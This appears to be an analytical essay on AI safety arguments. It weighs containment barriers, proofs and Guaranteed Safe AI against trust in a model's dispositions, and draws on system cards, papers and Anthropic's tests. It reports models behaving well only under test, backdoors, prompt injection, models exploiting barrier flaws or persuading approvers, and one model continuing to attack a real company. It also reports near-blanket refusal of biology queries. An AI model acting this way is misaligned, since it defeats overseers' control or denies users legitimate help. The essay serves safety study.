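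By September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 used different arguments for different dangers.

| Danger | Anthropic's judgement | Basis of the safety argument |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons | The company treats the model as able to | Filters on requests, vetted access, rewards for reporting flaws, and protection of the weights against theft |
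| Replacing the rare experts needed to invent new weapons | The model falls short, "with some uncertainty" | Inability, plus additional safeguards |
| Automating or greatly speeding up AI research | The model falls well short of the company's own researchers | Inability |

In the first row, the question of what the model can do is now much less important. Anthropic says that once the right protections are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold. The reason is test scores like Mythos 5.1's 0.58 on a virology exam with images, on which human experts averaged 0.221.

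In the second row, the inability argument is still in use, but some evidence weakens it. Experts rated the model's help with imagined attacks on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 is the level of a world-leading specialist. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert has yet given any model a 4. Anthropic also cites the model's weak original ideas, poor judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. But in another exercise, five biologists, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. Their plans scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which teams had the specialists, and the best team without one beat a specialist team on every measure. If the model can make up for a missing specialist in defensive work, the claim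 that it can't do so in weapons work has little margin for error.

Outsiders would struggle to check that claim. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, notes that the determination depends on human-intensive evaluations. These evaluations need scarce experts and a version of the model without safeguards, and few people outside the company have access to both.

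Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic reserves for vetted users, have identical weights. The public version is therefore confined, and anyone who stole the weights would have the full model. The card also does not list filtered training data among the protections against biological weapons. Confinement restricts honest users too. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched the earlier Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because dangerous work can look like ordinary research.

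The AI Security Institute expects even arguments based on safeguards to include some claim of inability. Misuse filters are designed to stop people with bad intentions, so a developer who relies on them must also argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm intentionally.

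## How far inability can replace trust in a model's dispositions

When developers can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, their main remaining options are to put barriers around the model or to train it to behave well and try to confirm that the training worked. Barriers are usually easier to check, which raises the question of whether good enough barriers would make the model's dispositions unimportant.

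### The case for substitution

A hospital that uses a firewall to block its coding agent from the internet does not need to know why the agent might try to connect. The firewall drops the connection whether the agent is following a planted instruction or pursuing an aim that its developers never intended. *Containment Verification* (2026) states the hope behind this approach in its subtitle, "AI Safety Guarantees Independent of Alignment", where alignment means giving a model the aims that people want it to have.

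Evidence about a model's aims comes mostly from tests, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) explains why tests can miss hidden aims. A model might recognize features that occur only in tests and behave well when it detects them. Someone involved in the training could also plant a backdoor, which makes the model behave badly in response to a secret trigger and is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing that trigger. Tests can miss ordinary weaknesses too. Testers evaluated ChatGPT in detail for several months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

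Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants have long known that testing alone cannot support very strong claims. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put the tolerable rate of fatal failures in aircraft at around one in a billion. By the rule used earlier for the million letters, confirming such a rate by testing would take about three billion trials without a failure. Engineers instead rely on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, which nobody has for a large neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend treating the AI as an unreliable component and guarding it with simpler parts that engineers understand. They see some merit in efforts to make the AI trustworthy, but would not let a critical system depend on those efforts.

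Barriers also limit the damage from prompt injection, which good dispositions cannot rule out. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* points out that even a perfectly aligned model may follow an attacker's helpful-sounding instruction.

### Harm through permitted actions

A permission check does not prevent harm done through permitted actions, as the same paper acknowledges. The hospital's agent could give a patient bad advice, write a booking program with a subtle flaw, or send the manager a report that omits the worst results.

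An invented example shows how much this can matter. Let *a* be the share of expected harm that comes from actions a barrier can forbid, and *e* the fraction of that harm the barrier stops. The harm that remains, as a share of the original, is

**a(1 − e) + (1 − a)**

The share of harm that comes from actions an operator can forbid varies with the job. Suppose it is 70 per cent for a hospital's office assistant, and that the barrier stops 99 per cent of that harm. Then 0.7 + 30 = 30.7 per cent of the original harm remains. Nearly 98 per cent of the remainder comes from permitted actions, where the hospital depends on the model's dispositions and skill, and on anyone who checks its work.

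| Agent | Harm through actions that can be forbidden | Harm through permitted actions | Harm left by a 99 per cent barrier | Part of the remainder that comes from permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form-filling agent | 95% | 5% | 5.95% | 84.0% |
| Office assistant | 70% | 30% | 30.7% | 97.7% |
| AI researcher | 20% | 80% | 80.2% | 99.8% |

An agent that fills in forms can choose only what to write in a few boxes, and a clerk can compare the entries with the original documents. An AI that does research produces conclusions and code that other people build on, so most of the harm it could do would come through its ordinary output.

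Improving the barrier further achieves little. If the office assistant's barrier stopped 99.9 per cent of forbidden harm instead of 99 per cent, the remaining harm would fall only from 30.7 to about 30.1 per cent. Halving the harm from permitted actions would reduce it to 15.7 per cent. The same is true of the form-filling agent, where 5.1 per cent of the harm would remain with the better barrier, compared with 3.45 per cent if the harm from permitted actions were halved.

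The calculation also overstates the barrier's benefit, because it assumes that blocked harm disappears and that the agent's workload stays the same. A model with a harmful aim might pursue it by permitted means. If a tenth of the blocked harm reappeared that way, 37.6 per cent of the office assistant's original expected harm would remain. If the barrier made the hospital confident enough to give the assistant 3.3 times as much work, the expected harm would return to its original level.

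Experiments give some support to the general point. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, highlights one study of agents that carry out transactions for customers. Intercepting most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead these agents to complete their tasks safely. The survey found the same pattern in two later benchmarks.

### Useful agents need authority

An agent that pays suppliers must be able to move money, and one that repairs software must be able to change it. Critics of strict permission checks argue that a list of allowed actions will be either too short to be useful or too long to be safe. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* replies that every useful deployment restricts its agent somehow, and that writing the restrictions down is better than relying on the model to infer them. Operators can add actions to the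 list when they need them.

Writing the list down makes the operator's choices visible, but each addition permits some harm that was previously forbidden. Once the hospital allows its agent to pay invoices, the agent is also permitted to pay fraudulent ones, though a limit on the amount can still prevent the largest frauds.

Even a perfectly written checker would have to refuse some harmless work, a limit that the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states for any fixed set of rules. A checker that refuses whatever it cannot prove safe might never approve anything dangerous, but its users will keep asking for exceptions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found no single method that approves every safe plan and no unsafe ones while also working on large systems, capturing what people meant and leaving the agent useful.

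### When models get better at finding flaws

Most barriers are software, and software has flaws. Suppose a barrier has ten, and a model has an independent 1 per cent chance of finding and using each one. Its chance of getting through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. A stronger model with a 10 per cent chance for each flaw would get through 65 per cent of the time. Engineers would have to remove nine of the ten flaws to bring the risk back down to about 10 per cent.

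ARIA (2026), Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, argues that mathematical proof can do this because it removes whole classes of flaw, whereas a patch removes one at a time. The best evidence comes from HACMS, an American military research programme. Its engineers used components with computer-checked proofs, including the small operating-system kernel seL4. These components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

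Such proofs have taken much expert labour, and the effort has risen steeply with the size of the system. They also assume that the hardware works as described. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips, much as cheap circuit boards defeated the encrypted memory of isolated processors. Proof therefore suits a firewall or a permission checker, which can be small, but it is much less help to a hospital whose containers all depend on the far larger Linux kernel.

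### Persuading the people who can open a barrier

Someone can usually approve exceptions, and a model that talks to that person may be able to persuade them to grant one. This may take little effort, since participants in Anthropic's approval experiment approved most of the dangerous commands without any special persuasion.

One reply is to limit how much a dangerous model can tell people, as Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Suppose the operator of a power grid asks a contained model for the cheapest safe schedule for its power stations. If a separate program proves that the model's answer is the only correct one, the model can only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,000 schedules were equally good, the choice among them could convey about 10 bits, which is still far too little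 to make an argument.

This works for a problem with a checkable answer. But the patient with the hospital letter wants an explanation in ordinary language, and any channel that can carry one can also carry persuasion. If an assistant has to converse, the hospital can at least allow only people who never talk to the model to open the barrier, and require two of them to agree.

### Barriers that AI writes

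If AI agents write the firewall rules and maintain the permission checker, the agents' dispositions affect the barrier too, because a careless or hostile agent might leave a gap in it.

Proof can partly replace trust in a model's dispositions, because a reader does not have to trust the author of a proof. An agent can write a program together with a proof that the program does what it should, and a small checker called a trusted kernel then verifies every step. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, such a checker can be written in a few hundred lines. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple adds that it would be much harder for a model to cheat this checker than to cheat a set of tests, since a proof has to cover every case.

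But the proof shows only that the program meets its specification, the formal statement of what it should do. Suppose the hospital asks for a guarantee that no patient record leaves its network, and the agent defines a patient record as any file in the records folder. Even with a flawless proof, the program could send out a letter about a patient that somebody had pasted into an email. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that automatic translations from ordinary language into formal specifications usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning, so a proof based on them can give false assurance.

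In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann likewise expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and their assumptions, which people will have to understand and audit. Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can help with this work still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. Even so, a specification is often far shorter than the program it describes, so careful reviewers can take less from the AI on trust.

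### Proofs about effects in the world

The barriers described so far forbid actions, such as opening a connection or making a payment. "Guaranteed Safe AI", the approach that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, would forbid outcomes instead. In principle this could cover harm that an agent does through permitted actions. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings;
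- a safety specification, which states which of those effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

The AI's outputs take effect only if the verifier approves them. The AI itself can remain as opaque as any current model.

The guarantee depends on how well the world model matches reality. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and the proof covers *n* steps, the system will meet the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

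**(1 − ε)ⁿ**

With a 0.1 per cent chance of error at each step, the chance of no error is 90.5 per cent over 100 steps but only 36.8 per cent over 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time and moving it to a safe mode if the verifier cannot renew the approval. A monitor would also check for observations that contradict the world model. If it found any, a simpler backup system would take over, because just switching off the controller could be dangerous, for example in a moving car.

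The safety specification needs a formal definition of harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues use a chatbot to show how difficult it is to write one. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. A common painkiller, for example, may help one patient and injure another who has kidney disease. The designers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. That would bring back the problem of the model's hidden aims, which the approach was supposed to avoid. They could also choose something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, but a capable system might learn to reduce complaints without reducing harm.

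Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do. They also recommend starting with narrow tasks that are easier to specify, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

### Whether a world model can be good enough

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal has "just moved" the problem, because its advocates still have to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather work out the specific threats directly. Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposals speculative. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists them among its priorities but says that verifiable world models "remain challenging to construct". Even if a world model predicts accurately, errors in what a system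 observes or remembers can still spread into unsafe decisions, according to the review *Towards Safe World Models* (2026).

Ammann replies that a world model can be inexact as long as its predictions are conservative. For example, it can correctly put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the exact value. Some critics had argued that nobody could prove a new virus harmless without simulating an entire human body. Ammann suggests checking each of the virus's proteins against the surface proteins of human cells, and rejecting any virus that might be able to enter a cell.

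This is a much smaller problem than simulating a body, though Ammann accepts that it is still beyond current capabilities. The test would also rule out some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. It addresses only one named harm, so a virus that destroys crops could pass. A cautious model can make a proof possible, but each new kind of harm needs its own model, which may rule out further useful work.

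Ammann also concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots, because ordinary language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. It is better suited to electrical grids and supply chains, whose processes are well understood. Proofs about effects could therefore reduce the harm a control system does through permitted commands, but they would not reduce most of the harm from bad advice and misleading reports.

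### A guard's picture of the world

The need for a world model also affects much simpler safeguards. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model". They contrast a self-driving car with a drone, whose conventional navigation system can tell whether it has left its permitted airspace and whose conventional guidance system can bring it back. Neither system uses machine learning, so engineers can assure both by established methods.

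A guard that keeps a car away from pedestrians needs their locations, which usually come from a learned perception system. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. The car's radar detected the victim 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle, and never correctly predicted the victim's path. A guard that used the same information would not have predicted a collision, so it would not have intervened. The hospital's permission checker has a similar weakness, because it relies on labels that somebody may have assigned wrongly.

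One solution is to give the guard its own, simpler picture of its surroundings. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes emergency brakes that use radar and basic calculations. These are easier to assure but crude, and might stop the car abruptly for a cardboard box. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore add a second AI system that notices the unidentified object earlier and changes lanes. Nobody can give strong assurance for this middle layer, but it only has to make emergency braking rare. Designers can sometimes also simplify the task, for example by giving a driverless bus its own track so that it doesn't need to recognize cyclists.

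### Progress since 2024

ARIA is spending £59 million on a programme that Dalrymple designed to put Guaranteed Safe AI into practice. The programme originally aimed to run AI under mathematical guarantees in physical systems such as power grids, and to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs.

In late 2025 ARIA redirected the programme, moving £18 million from training specialized models to tools for writing and checking proofs, because general models were improving faster than it had expected. It then cancelled the planned second phase of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is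 less likely than before.

A gatekeeper protects only the people who use one, and powerful models are now available without one. None of these reasons shows that the proofs are impossible, but the change means that the programme will test proofs about physical effects, the boldest part of the proposal, less than planned.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple says he has turned his attention to what kind of character a model should have. He still considers containment sound as engineering, and compares unsafe AI to uranium, which people can use inside an engineered container. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that he finds current models more aligned than he had anticipated, but it also warns that alignment is still "on easy mode" because the models are not really superhuman.

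### When both safeguards fail

When a barrier fails, the model's dispositions determine what it does next. In Anthropic's accidentally connected tests, one model stopped after it recognized that it was attacking a real company, while another continued despite recognizing this.

If B means that the barrier fails and D that the model then misbehaves, the probability that both happen is

**P(B and D) = P(B) × P(D given B)**

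Suppose the barrier and the model's dispositions each fail 1 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 cases. If the model misbehaves in half of the cases in which the barrier has failed, both fail together once in 200 cases, which is 50 times as often.

Bloomfield and Rushby warn against assuming that components fail independently. They see no feasible way to confirm this to the standard critical systems need, although engineers can gain modest confidence in it and look for evidence against it. Some situations are hard for every component, and testers keep finding new ones no matter how many they have already covered.

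With AI, the two safeguards can fail together more directly, because a model with a harmful aim may break the barrier itself. The failures are more plausibly independent when the barrier fails for a reason unrelated to the model, such as a technician's mistake, but even then they can share a cause. In Anthropic's tests, the same misunderstanding left the network open and led to the false statement in the prompts, and that statement may have made the models behave worse.

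Other causes could also make both the model's dispositions and the barrier fail. A planted email could mislead both the hospital's assistant and the manager who approves its requests. A company rushing to release a model might cut short both its training and the work on its sandbox. If a closely related model wrote the barrier, it may have missed the same flaws that the agent would miss in a review. An operator can remove some of these shared causes by having a separate team configure and test the barrier, and by giving that team the authority to delay a release.

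Good dispositions also help before a barrier fails by reducing how often a model tries to cross it, much as Bloomfield and Rushby's middle layer reduces how often the emergency brakes are needed. If a barrier fails once in every 1,000 attempts, a model that makes 10,000 attempts a year will get through about ten times a year, while one that makes ten attempts a year will get through about once a century. This holds only if the attempts are careless or random, because a model that waited until it had found a flaw might succeed on its first attempt.

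The attempts a barrier blocks are evidence about a model's dispositions. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend tracking minor violations as early warnings, such as how often a car comes within a metre of a pedestrian. The hospital could similarly count how many forbidden actions its agent proposes per thousand tasks, and investigate if the number rises after an update. A low count would provide little evidence about a model that waits for a flaw in the barrier before attempting anything forbidden. The count would also miss bad advice and misleading reports, which no barrier blocks, so the hospital would have to check samples of the agent's work for them.
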